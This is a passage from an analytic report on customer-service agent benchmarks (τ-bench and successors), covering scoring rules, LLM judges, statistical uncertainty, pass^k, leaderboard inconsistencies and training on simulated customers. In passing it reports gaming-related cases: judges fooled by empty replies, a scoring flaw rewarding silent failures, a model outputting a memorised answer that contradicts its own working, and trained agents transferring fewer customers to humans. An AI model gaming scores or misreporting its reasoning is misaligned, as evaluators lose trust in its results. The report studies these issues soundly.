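|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Each additional mismatched write was associated with 55% to 92% lower odds of success in retail and 87% to 96% lower odds in airline. (The paper's text swaps these two ranges.) For reads, the reduction was at most 19%. Writes made up only 14% to 18% of all steps, and Cuadron and colleagues conclude that a small number of risky steps accounts for most failures.

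Much of this pattern follows from the marking rule. If the answer key has one return, an agent that files none fails, and so does one that files the return but also cancels another order, because either mistake leaves the database wrong. An unnecessary look-up cannot change the database. Even if agents made equally serious mistakes in look-ups and writes, a rule that compares databases would make the writes look decisive.

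A conversation can pass despite a mismatch in write calls; otherwise, the odds ratios for writes would be close to zero. For GPT-5 in retail, one mismatch would lower an 80% chance of passing only to about 58%. Some agents probably reached the right database state with a different number of calls, or made calls that returned an error and changed nothing.

The regression also misses some bad writes and probably understates the effect of bad reads. An agent that sends Davis's refund to the wrong card fails, but its distance is zero because it made exactly one write, as the key requires. It may have chosen the wrong card because it never looked up how she paid, in which case the missing look-up caused the failure through the write. The regression therefore can't show that mistakes in gathering information are nearly harmless.

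Experiments with the safeguard give better evidence that checks before write actions help. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking passed 58.0% without the safeguard. Reminding it of the rules before each write raised this to 68.0%, asking the customer to confirm each write raised it to 68.7%, and doing both raised it to 78.7%. In retail, each measure alone raised the score from 66.9% to about 81%, but using both raised it to only 77.7%.

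These gains come from an intervention, so they don't depend on counting writes after the fact. But Cuadron and colleagues didn't try the same reminders before look-ups, where they might also have helped. The confirmation step also gives the simulated customer, whose instructions describe the desired outcome, an extra chance to correct the agent.

### Marking with a language model

A language model can read the whole conversation, so it can detect that the agent filed a return before the customer agreed to it. It can also accept "about 42 dollars" as a reasonable answer. It may be able to assess an unusual solution like the cabin upgrade, although people disagree about that one too.

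The score then depends partly on the judge's accuracy. When GPT-5 judged its own airline conversations, it flagged 32 passes as corrupt. Cao and colleagues checked these by hand and agreed with 30 of the flags. That is good evidence that the judge rarely flagged violations that hadn't occurred, at least for that model and domain. Finding out how many violations it missed would also require checking the conversations it approved. Judging its own conversations could make GPT-5 too lenient, and a check of flagged cases wouldn't reveal that.

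Other judges have been less consistent. The two models that Koren and colleagues used as judges disagreed considerably about how many rules the same airline requests would violate. If a benchmark used a judge to decide which conversations pass, replacing the judge could change every agent's score even if the agents stayed the same.

A judge can also pass an agent that does nothing. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply as correct when the right answer was "N/A". They recommend that benchmark builders test a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it, and make sure that agents can't manipulate it.

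Benchmark builders can also make the rules stricter without using a judge. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) passes an agent only if it meets nine conditions. Among other things, the agent must complete a valid sequence of steps, give the exact answer, cite the exact records that support it, make the permitted change and change nothing else. An agent that said nothing or printed every record would fail. The benchmark also records the first condition the agent missed and how the trial ended.

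This works because the agent must submit its answer in JSON, a fixed format that a program can compare exactly. But a customer like Davis expects ordinary sentences, and there are many good ways to explain why she can't have both a return and an exchange.

A program can check some of the retail rules. For example, it can use the log of tool calls to check whether the agent looked up the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before its first write action. It is harder to determine whether the customer clearly agreed, because a "yes" might answer a different question. A benchmark could use a program to check the database and the identity lookup, and use a judge only for questions such as whether the customer agreed. A person could then check a sample of both the judge's passes and its failures.

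## Small task sets, repeated trials and the uncertainty of a score

Even if every task is marked correctly, a score is uncertain because each domain has very few tasks: 50 in airline, 115 in retail, 114 in telecom and 97 in banking. An agent that scores 70% in airline has passed 35 tasks, and a slightly different choice of tasks could easily have changed that to 30 or 40.

### Why the task sets are small

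Handwritten tasks take a lot of work to check. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo, for at least 4,600 conversations, and inspected the tasks the model rarely or never passed. They say the work requires a deep understanding of both the domain and the agents.

They defend the small set as choosing quality over quantity, arguing that many trials of a few good tasks can reveal a great deal about an agent. Marking is automatic, so researchers can run each task as often as they like. Trials also cost little compared with an expert's time. In 2024 a retail conversation cost about 61 cents, with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer.

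The argument is sound for wrong answer keys. If a fifth of the keys are wrong, adding more tasks of the same quality makes the score more precise without correcting the error. But the Amazon audit found such errors in τ-bench despite the care that went into it. Repeating a task also doesn't measure how an agent handles requests that no task covers.

### The margin around a single score

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the agent's true pass rate. It can be derived in a few steps for one trial per task:

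1. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and call the true pass rate p.
2. A pass lies 1 − p from the average and a fail lies p from it. Passes make up a share p of the results, so the average squared distance, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
3. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n.
4. The standard error is the square root: SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

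About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so researchers usually report the score plus or minus that amount. The margins below are worked examples, not figures published with the benchmarks.

| Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 (airline) | 6.5 points | ±13 | 57% to 83% |
| 80% | 115 (retail) | 3.7 points | ±7 | 73% to 87% |
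| 51% | 97 (banking) | 5.1 points | ±10 | 41% to 61% |
| 83% | 26 (airline, cleaned) | 7.4 points | ±14 | 69% to 97% |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The 26-task row corresponds to the best result on Princeton's cleaned airline set. The next two accuracies on that set are 80.8% and 78.5%. The top three results span 4.6 points, which is equivalent to little more than one task.

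A model's score can change even when the tasks stay the same. GPT-4o averaged 61.2% on the retail tasks over at least three trials per task, but it passed 65.2% when Yao and colleagues took one trial of each task to study its failures.

The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a top telecom score of 99.1%, equivalent to passing 113 of 114 tasks. The formula gives this score an interval of 97.4% to 100.8%, and it would give a perfect score a margin of zero. The *Wilson interval*, a standard alternative for proportions, is 95.2% to 99.8% for 113 passes and 96.7% to 100% for 114.

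Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the simple formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated tests of agents whose true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 tasks, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The choice makes little difference for mid-range scores, but it matters a good deal for recent models, many of which score near the top. For 35 passes in 50, the Wilson interval is 56% to 81%, close to the one in the table.

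### What more trials can reduce

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and part from the agent's varying results on the same task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let xᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task i in a single trial. The *variance between tasks*, B, measures how much xᵢ differs from one task to another. The *variance within tasks*, W, is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is zero if the agent always gets the same result on a task. Together they add up to p(1 − p). With K trials of each of n tasks, the standard error is:

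SE = √((B + W/K) / n)

More trials reduce only W. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of trials on 50 tasks. The steady agent always passes the same 30 tasks and fails the other 20. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing each task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between tasks (B) | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance within tasks (W) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 95% margin with one trial per task | ±14 points | ±14 points |
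| 95% margin with eight trials per task | ±14 points | ±5 points |

Running each task eight times gives researchers no more information about the steady agent than running it once. Treating the 400 conversations as 400 independent tasks would wrongly give this agent a margin of ±5 as well.

Two recent models come surprisingly close to these extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average:

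| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 trials | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed in some trials | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |
| Standard error after 20 trials | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |

With one trial per task, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points for both Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Running each task 20 times lowered it by 29% for Kimi-K3 but only 7% for GPT-6 Astra, which usually got the same result on a task from one trial to the next.

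Which variance matters depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know whether a prompt change altered the results on these 50 tasks needs to consider only W. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to a driving test with public questions, where the goal is to know those questions. Anyone who wants to know how the agent would do on other requests also needs to consider B, which is usually harder to reduce.

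Even an interval that includes B is weak evidence about customer service in general. Its calculation assumes that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger set, but researchers wrote them to be challenging and easy to mark rather than sampling them from real customers' requests. At best, the interval applies to other tasks that the same people might have written in the same way.

Running agents at a temperature of 0, as in τ-bench and τ²-bench, makes their wording vary less but doesn't solve the problem. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because this may only move variance from within questions to between them, where more trials can't remove it. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples. Wang observed a similar shift on a coding test. Most of the variance was between questions at a temperature of 0.2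 and within questions at 0.8, but the total stayed about the same.

### Tasks built from the same parts

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful in telecom, where many tasks share the same phone faults.

If tasks come in groups of m and two tasks from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of grouping on school maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem had its own template and 9.2 points when ten templates each produced ten problems.

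Even weak correlations between tasks can make a score less certain. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

The telecom tasks probably lie between these cases. The formula doesn't fit them neatly, because an average task contains about four faults and so belongs to several groups at once. Researchers could instead resample whole faults, or leave out one fault at a time and measure how much the score changes. Until someone does, the margin of ±7 points that the simple formula gives for a telecom score of 80% is best read as a minimum.

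### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose one agent passes 92 of the 115 retail tasks (80%) and another passes 86 (75%). If the two results came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 5.5 points. The difference of 5.2 points would then have a margin of ±10.8.

But both agents faced the same tasks, and most tasks that are easy for one are easy for the other. A *paired comparison* uses this by looking at the difference on each task. Tasks that both pass or both fail contribute nothing to the gap. Say the results are as follows:

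| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent passes | 82 | 10 |
| First agent fails | 4 | 19 |

The gap depends entirely on the 14 tasks that only one agent passed. If only the first agent passes b of the n tasks and only the second passes c, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. That gives 3.2 points here, which reduces the margin of error from ±10.8 to ±6.3. The interval still runs from −1 to +12 points, so a lead of 80% to 75% on one trial per task doesn't show that the first agent is better.

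Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, two agents scoring near 80% on retail tasks would need to be roughly seven points apart for the difference to be statistically significant, and two near 70% on airline tasks about 13 points.

Pairing and averaging work best together. On a coding test with 164 questions, a difference in scores had to be at least 11 points to be statistically significant without either method, eight points with one of them, and between two and four points with both. Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, mainly in areas such as coding and maths. The gain may be smaller with a simulated customer, because it can behave differently towards each agent on the same task.

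A developer can also calculate in advance what a test can detect. Miller calculates how many tasks are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. He assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, that the models' pass rates have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, and that there is no variance within tasks. His answer is 969, but he mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference. The correct value is 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730.

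The table shows the gap, in percentage points, that a test would detect 80% of the time with smaller task sets. The values come from the corrected calculation, which now includes variance within tasks.

| Trials per task for each agent | 50 tasks | 115 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| 20 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

These figures assume an average pass rate of 50%, so they overstate the gap needed to distinguish agents that pass nearly everything. Choosing task quality over quantity also reduces precision. Running 115 tasks four times each takes 460 conversations per agent and can detect a gap of about 11 points. Running 460 different tasks once each would take the same number of conversations and detect a gap of about eight points. New tasks are therefore a better use of conversations than repeated trials, but they take work to write.

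### Measuring whether an agent repeats its successes

A steady agent and an erratic one can have the same average pass rate. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k trials, averaged over tasks. The older *pass@k*, which comes from code generation, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. There, a programmer can produce several solutions, test them and keep one that works, but a support agent can't discard an attempt in which it sent a refund to the wrong person.

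Both can be estimated from more than k trials. If an agent passes c of n trials of a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For example, suppose an agent passes three of four trials. There are six ways to choose two of the four, and three of those pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Every pair contains at least one pass, so pass@2 is 1.

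Squaring the observed pass rate, as in (3/4)² = 0.5625, gives an estimate of pass^2 that is too high on average. An unbiased estimate of pass^k requires at least k trials per task, so the four runs per task in τ²-bench can't support estimates beyond pass^4.

GPT-4o's retail result from 2024 lies between the steady and erratic agents:

| | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
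| GPT-4o, retail | 0.61 | below 0.25 |
| Erratic agent | 0.60 | 0.017 |

The erratic agent's chance of solving a task in all eight trials is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%. GPT-4o did much better, so it must have solved some tasks reliably, but it was inconsistent on most of the tasks it could solve.

The ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether a score counts tasks passed at least once or tasks passed in every trial. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 passed 94% of tasks at least once in 20 trials and GPT-6 Astra passed 71%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 46% of tasks in all 20 and Kimi-K3 passed 13%.

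Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, which they calculated by raising each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate counts a task as zero if it has fewer than k passes, and so barely separates weak models on hard tasks. But their method biases scores upward, since a task passed 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, equals the plain count of 241 tasks out of 507, so the published column seems to mix the two methods.

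### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^k measures how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. In pass^8, all eight trials use the same hidden instructions, records and answer key. Mei Davis wants to return the same water bottle each time, and only the wording and course of the conversation change. A high pass^8 therefore doesn't mean that eight different customers in a row would get the right result.

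Pass^k also doesn't measure how many customers an agent fails. If real requests resembled the tasks, the steady and erratic agents would each fail 40 out of 100 customers. The steady agent would still be easier to manage, because a company could find out which requests it can't handle and send them to a person, while the erratic agent could fail on any request. This difference in predictability seems a better reason to care about pass^k than the idea that a company needs eight successes in a row.

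Some of the inconsistency may also come from the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made critical errors in 12% of retail conversations. If such errors occurred at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of 60% and a pass^8 of 36%. Their review used a different simulated customer from the 2024 experiment, so these figures don't correct GPT-4o's result, but they show how quickly a modest error rate builds up over repeated trials.

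Benchmarks also differ in what makes trials vary. In the original τ-bench, trials vary mainly because of the customer's wording. Li and colleagues let the agent vary more, running most agents at a temperature of 1.0 and the customer at 0.3. They also repeated the customer's opening message word for word and counted server errors as failures, so a model with an unreliable server would look less consistent.

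Researchers could isolate the agent's part by saving a conversation just before a write action and having the agent continue from there many times. Pass^k alone can't isolate it because it records only how each whole conversation ended.

### What published scores come with

Advice on reporting scores is fairly consistent. Miller, of Anthropic, recommends giving the number of tasks and the standard error with every score, using paired differences to compare models, and adjusting for groups of related tasks. Wang adds that leaderboards should release the results for each task, ideally from several trials, so that outsiders can compare any two models.

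Papers differ in whether they report the uncertainty of their scores. Yao and colleagues ran at least three trials per task, but their main results table gives averages without margins of error. Li and colleagues, with 20 trials, report a standard error for every domain and a 95% interval for every overall score. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating such intervals, most evaluation results appear without an error bar.

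Published error bars can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line, for basing its intervals on reruns alone. These intervals leave out B, so they apply only to the tasks tested.

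The independent tester Vals AI prints margins beside scores in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), such as 40.00% ±5.90. Readers need to know whether such a margin is a standard error or a 95% margin, which is about twice as large. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions and repeats for each test. Artificial Analysis reports 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5% as its top three banking scores. The first and third differ by less than one task out of 97, so the order is almost no evidence of which model is better.

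Developers' reports seem to be moving towards repeated trials. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 averages scores over five trials unless it states otherwise. Vellum, a software vendor, reports that the announcement of Fable 5.1 gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on a science benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap much larger than those errors. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0%, and its 4.3-point lead over Fable 5 could easily be chance.

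## Why scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable

Two websites that collect benchmark results rank Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5 in opposite orders. Steel.dev's *tau bench* list has Qwen ahead by 68.4% to 63.2%, while Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* list has GLM-5 ahead by 89.7% to 86.7%. Both models score at least 18 points higher on Codesota, a gap too large to be chance. Steel.dev took GLM-5's score from the benchmark's official leaderboard, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer, and Qwen's from its developer's blog. Those two scores may not come from the same tasks.

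### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows how scores have risen since GPT-4o. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4.1, and the Claude scores come from Anthropic's own system cards. The last two rows come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which ran the English tasks as a baseline for a Japanese version.

| Model | Released | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
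| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61% | 35% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 70.2% | 53.0% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 86.8% | 63% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 86.2% | 70% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 88.9% | 70.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9% | – | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 81.3% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 88.9% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

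Telecom went from the hardest of the three domains to the easiest within months. When Barres and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, the best models passed 34% to 49% of its tasks. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had scored 98.7% and Opus 4.6 had scored 99.3%, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* later listed GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The last three scores differ by less than one task out of 114, so telecom is saturated.

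Airline is also close to saturation, though faulty tasks make this hard to see from the headline scores. Yano and colleagues found six airline tasks that still had faults in 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 27.8% of its trials on them. On the 41 tasks that needed no changes, it passed 95.1%, while GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 94.3% and 93.5%. The scores on these 41 tasks are probably slightly too high, because Yano and colleagues looked for faults mainly among tasks that GLM-5.2 had failed at least twice in three attempts.

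Retail is harder to judge. Opus 4.6's 91.9% is almost equal to the 92% limit that the Amazon audit estimated for the original tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 82.5% of trials on the 80 retail tasks that Yano and colleagues left unchanged, so there is still room for improvement. On all the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, scored 85.7% and unexpectedly beat GPT-5.6 Sol by four points. That gap could be chance, and gpt-oss-120b may also have benefited from serving as a judge of retail conversations.

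AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford measurement database, marks the whole benchmark as saturated, which is roughly true for the leading models but not for others. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, from October 2026, scored 94.7% in telecom, 76.7% in airline, 69.9% in retail and 38.1% in banking. Its telecom score alone would place it within five points of the best models. Banking still has the most room for improvement, with the best published scores around 51%.

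There seem to be no published retail, airline or telecom scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored highest overall among the proprietary models on Yano and colleagues' Japanese version of the benchmark, with 84.5% in retail, 90.7% in airline and 99.4% in telecom.

### One model with two very different telecom scores

When Sierra opened its *τ-Bench leaderboard*, it complained that developers rarely share their prompts, settings and compute budgets. These can make a large difference to scores. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 passed 99.25% of telecom trials, averaged over five trials per task. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that the same model passed all three runs on only 39.5% of telecom tasks.

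The first figure is pass^1 and the second is pass^3, but this difference explains very little of the gap. If 0.75% of trials fail, at most 2.25% of sets of three trials can contain a failure, so Anthropic's result implies a pass^3 of at least 97.7%.

The remaining 58 points must come mainly from how the two teams ran the test. Anthropic let the model reason at maximum effort with its default sampling settings. The other team set the temperature to 0, limited each response to 4,096 tokens and had GPT-4.1 play the customer. So many settings differ that it is impossible to tell which one mattered most.

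The second team then changed only the scaffold, and Opus 4.6's pass^3 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Their scaffold holds back each write action, and each attempt to give up, until it has checked it:

1. The agent proposes a tool call or message.
2. If this would change a record, a program checks it against facts such as dates and amounts. A small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change.
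3. If the agent is about to hand the customer over or say that nothing more can be done, the small model goes through a checklist of troubleshooting steps.
4. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and another try. It can revise a write action twice and a handover once, after which its next proposal goes ahead unchecked.

All eight agents improved in telecom, by an average of 16.9 points. The checklist probably helped most, because agents there failed mainly by giving up too early. However, the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. In airline, where the team switched off the handover check, four of six agents improved and two got worse.

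The scaffold also changed the gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 led Opus 4.6 by 74.6% to 39.5% with the ordinary scaffold, but by only 82.5% to 80.7% with the checks in place. A company that planned to build such checks would learn little from the 35-point gap.

Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard has similar cases on the original tasks. It lists o4-mini at high effort twice, at 56% (tied for first of 26 entries) and at 18% (third from last). GPT-5 also appears twice, at 48% and 30%. The likely reason is that Princeton used two scaffolds, one made for this benchmark and a general-purpose one that also runs coding and science tests. Each entry is a single run of 50 tasks, but chance wouldn't produce a 38-point gap.

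### Task versions, prompts and effort

Anthropic ran three models on both the original airline tasks and a version it had corrected. Opus 4.5 went from 70.1% to 87.8%, Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%, and Opus 4.1 from 63% to 77.9%. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 grew from 0.1 points on the original tasks to 10.4 points on the corrected ones.

Opus 4.5 gained the most from the corrections, perhaps because some of them addressed loopholes it had used to help customers with basic economy tickets. The corrections may be fair, but they came from the developer whose model had lost marks. The same system card also reports the uncorrected score as 70.1% in one place and 67.9% in another.

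Anthropic advised against comparing models on the original airline tasks, and it left the airline domain out of its February 2026 results because the benchmark had not yet adopted Anthropic's corrections. A month later, Sierra released corrected tasks under the same domain names. An airline score may now come from the original tasks, one of several corrected sets, or Princeton's selection of 26 tasks.

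Prompts can change as well. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic added instructions to the agent's prompt to address Claude's known failure modes, and to the telecom customer's prompt to stop the customer from ending conversations incorrectly. Anthropic doesn't say how much either addition affected the score.

The second addition changes the test itself. The simulated telecom customer's earlier errors would have kept even a perfect agent at about 94%. Fixing them is sensible and may partly explain the 98% scores. But a rival tested without the fix would be at a disadvantage of up to six points, in a domain where the leading scores are less than one point apart. The choice of model to play the customer can matter more, as the experiments with different simulators showed. Anthropic used Opus 4.1 for the customer, while many researchers use GPT-4.1.

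Even a prompt instruction that looks harmless can affect scores. The original prompt tells agents to write output in JSON. When Yano and colleagues translated the benchmark, Kimi-K3 sometimes answered Japanese customers in JSON instead of sentences. Its retail score was 49.1% in Japanese, compared with 82.5% in English, and the researchers think the instruction explains part of the drop.

Reasoning effort is difficult to compare because companies use the same words for different amounts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind Princeton's leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave Claude models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high" effort. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its "high" setting means. Anthropic allowed most of its models 64,000 tokens, but its retail and telecom scores for Opus 4.5 come from runs without extended reasoning. Those scores appear in the same row as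 Sonnet 4.5's scores with extended reasoning.

More effort doesn't reliably help, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons across nine benchmarks. Still, effort may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, at its default effort, scored only 85.1% in telecom in the table above, well below the 98.7% that Anthropic lists for the older GPT-5.2.

A limit on the number of steps, such as the 30 that Shim and colleagues allowed, mostly lowers the scores of agents that talk or check a lot. Repeating each detail back to the customer, for example, could lower an agent's score under such a limit but raise it without one.

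The model served under a given name can also change. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day that version was released, but kept the old name. Another provider, OpenRouter, could answer one call with a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next with the same model at 8-bit. The effect of precision may be small, as Kolibri-1 scored 94.7% in telecom at 8 bits and 94.4% at 16.

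### Failed replies that don't count

Yano and colleagues found a flaw in the benchmark's code that could put a very weak model at the top of a leaderboard. If an agent returns an empty reply or a badly formed tool call, the code treats this as a technical fault. It retries up to three times and, if the fault persists, drops the trial from the average, so an agent that writes nothing on a hard task loses no marks for it.

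With this rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% in the airline domain, more than any of the much larger models Yano and colleagues tested. Half of its 150 trials ended in empty replies and were excluded, so the score was 70 passes out of the remaining 75. Counting the empty replies as failures would have given 47%. When Yano and colleagues reran the test with a corrected rule, the model scored 28.7%, presumably lower than 47% because it also no longer got several attempts at each reply.

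The correction changed little for strong models, which rarely return nothing. Kimi-K3's airline score rose from 72.7% to 80.0%, but a stricter rule shouldn't raise a model's score, so the increase was probably due to chance.

### When the answers are already known

The tasks, databases and answer keys are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Memorising the keys would help an agent most on faulty tasks. For example, if a customer has two credit cards and the key accepts only one, the agent would choose that one.

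Developers try to keep test material out of training data. Anthropic removes documents that share long runs of text with a benchmark, and documents containing marker strings that some test builders add for this purpose. It concedes that this doesn't always work, and rephrased versions of competition maths problems got past the filters. On one such problem, Opus 4.5's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the total as 237, the correct answer to the problem.

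Customer-service tasks would be hard to filter in the same way, because a conversation log contains the customer's wishes in new words, along with the tool calls that solve the task. A Japanese translation also shares hardly any text with the English original. Sierra publishes the full conversations behind its leaderboard entries so that others can check them, but this also gives future models more worked solutions to learn from. Princeton encrypts its logs and lets researchers decrypt them. That seems the better compromise, because anyone can still inspect the evidence but a web crawler can't read it.

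The scores give mild evidence that memorisation was still limited in 2025. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original airline tasks, close to the maximum the Amazon audit estimated for an agent that follows the policy. A model that had memorised the incorrect answer keys could have scored much higher.

In one case, the prompt contained answers to test tasks. The benchmark's official code includes a *few-shot* agent, which shows the model worked examples before the conversation starts. Kapoor and colleagues used this agent for their airline runs, which covered 12 combinations of model and settings and cost about 1,000 dollars. They then had a language model search the logs for unusual behaviour, and found that the file of worked examples included tasks from the test itself.

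Kapoor and colleagues excluded all these results from their October 2025 paper and call the affected scores meaningless. On 8 December, Princeton also removed the results from its public leaderboard, which now uses an agent without worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many tasks had leaked or how much the scores had risen, so readers can't correct the scores. Older airline scores from the few-shot agent are therefore unusable, even though the agent came from the benchmark's builders.

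### Training on simulated customers

A model can also improve through training on tasks of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, did this with three Qwen3 models. They first trained each model on about 2,000 synthetic examples of tool use from nine other scenarios, then had it serve customers simulated by GPT-4o and rewarded it for success.

The reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The model attempted each task eight times, and the training method compared the attempts with one another:

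advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the agent's messages and tool calls from the passes more likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, their scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that task. Zhao and colleagues went through their 165 tasks 25 times, for a total of about 33,000 conversations.

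One training setup dropped the requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent trained this way gets full reward for returning a water bottle for a customer named Mei Davis, even if it never mentions the $41.64 she could have saved on the exchange.

The training set consisted of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Those are exactly the numbers of test tasks, so Zhao and colleagues almost certainly trained on the tasks that they then used to score the models. The table shows the results for the largest model, in per cent:

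| Test | Original model | After synthetic examples | After simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 47.6 | 58.9 | 72.6 |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 19.6 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| ACEBench Agent | 72.5 | 76.6 | 82.5 |

The first four rows are weak evidence of how the model would handle new situations, because it had practised in the same shop and airline under much the same rules. On τ-bench retail, it beat GPT-4.1, which scored 66.5%, but it had 25 rounds of practice on those tasks during the experiment and GPT-4.1 had none.

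Telecom is the best test of transfer because none of the training tasks came from it. The trained model scored only 3.5 points higher than the original there. The two smaller models gained about three points each, so the improvement may be real, but it is far below the 17 to 28 points gained in the domains used for training. The gain on BFCL came mostly from the synthetic examples. When Zhao and colleagues skipped those and trained directly with simulated customers, the BFCL score didn't improve.

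There is some evidence that the model learned more than the details of one shop. In telecom, the share of required conditions it met rose from 23.7% to 45.1%, so it got further with repairs it didn't finish. It also improved by ten points on ACEBench, which has different scenarios. Asking the right questions and calling tools in a sensible order should help in any company.

Other changes look more like adaptation to the test. The model transferred fewer customers to a human as training went on. Zhao and colleagues count this as greater efficiency, which it sometimes will be, but rewarding completed tasks also discourages an agent from transferring customers who should be helped by a person. Nobody tested the model with real customers. GPT-4o simulated the customer in training and GPT-4.1 did so in the tests, so the model may have learned how to get answers from simulated customers of that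 kind.

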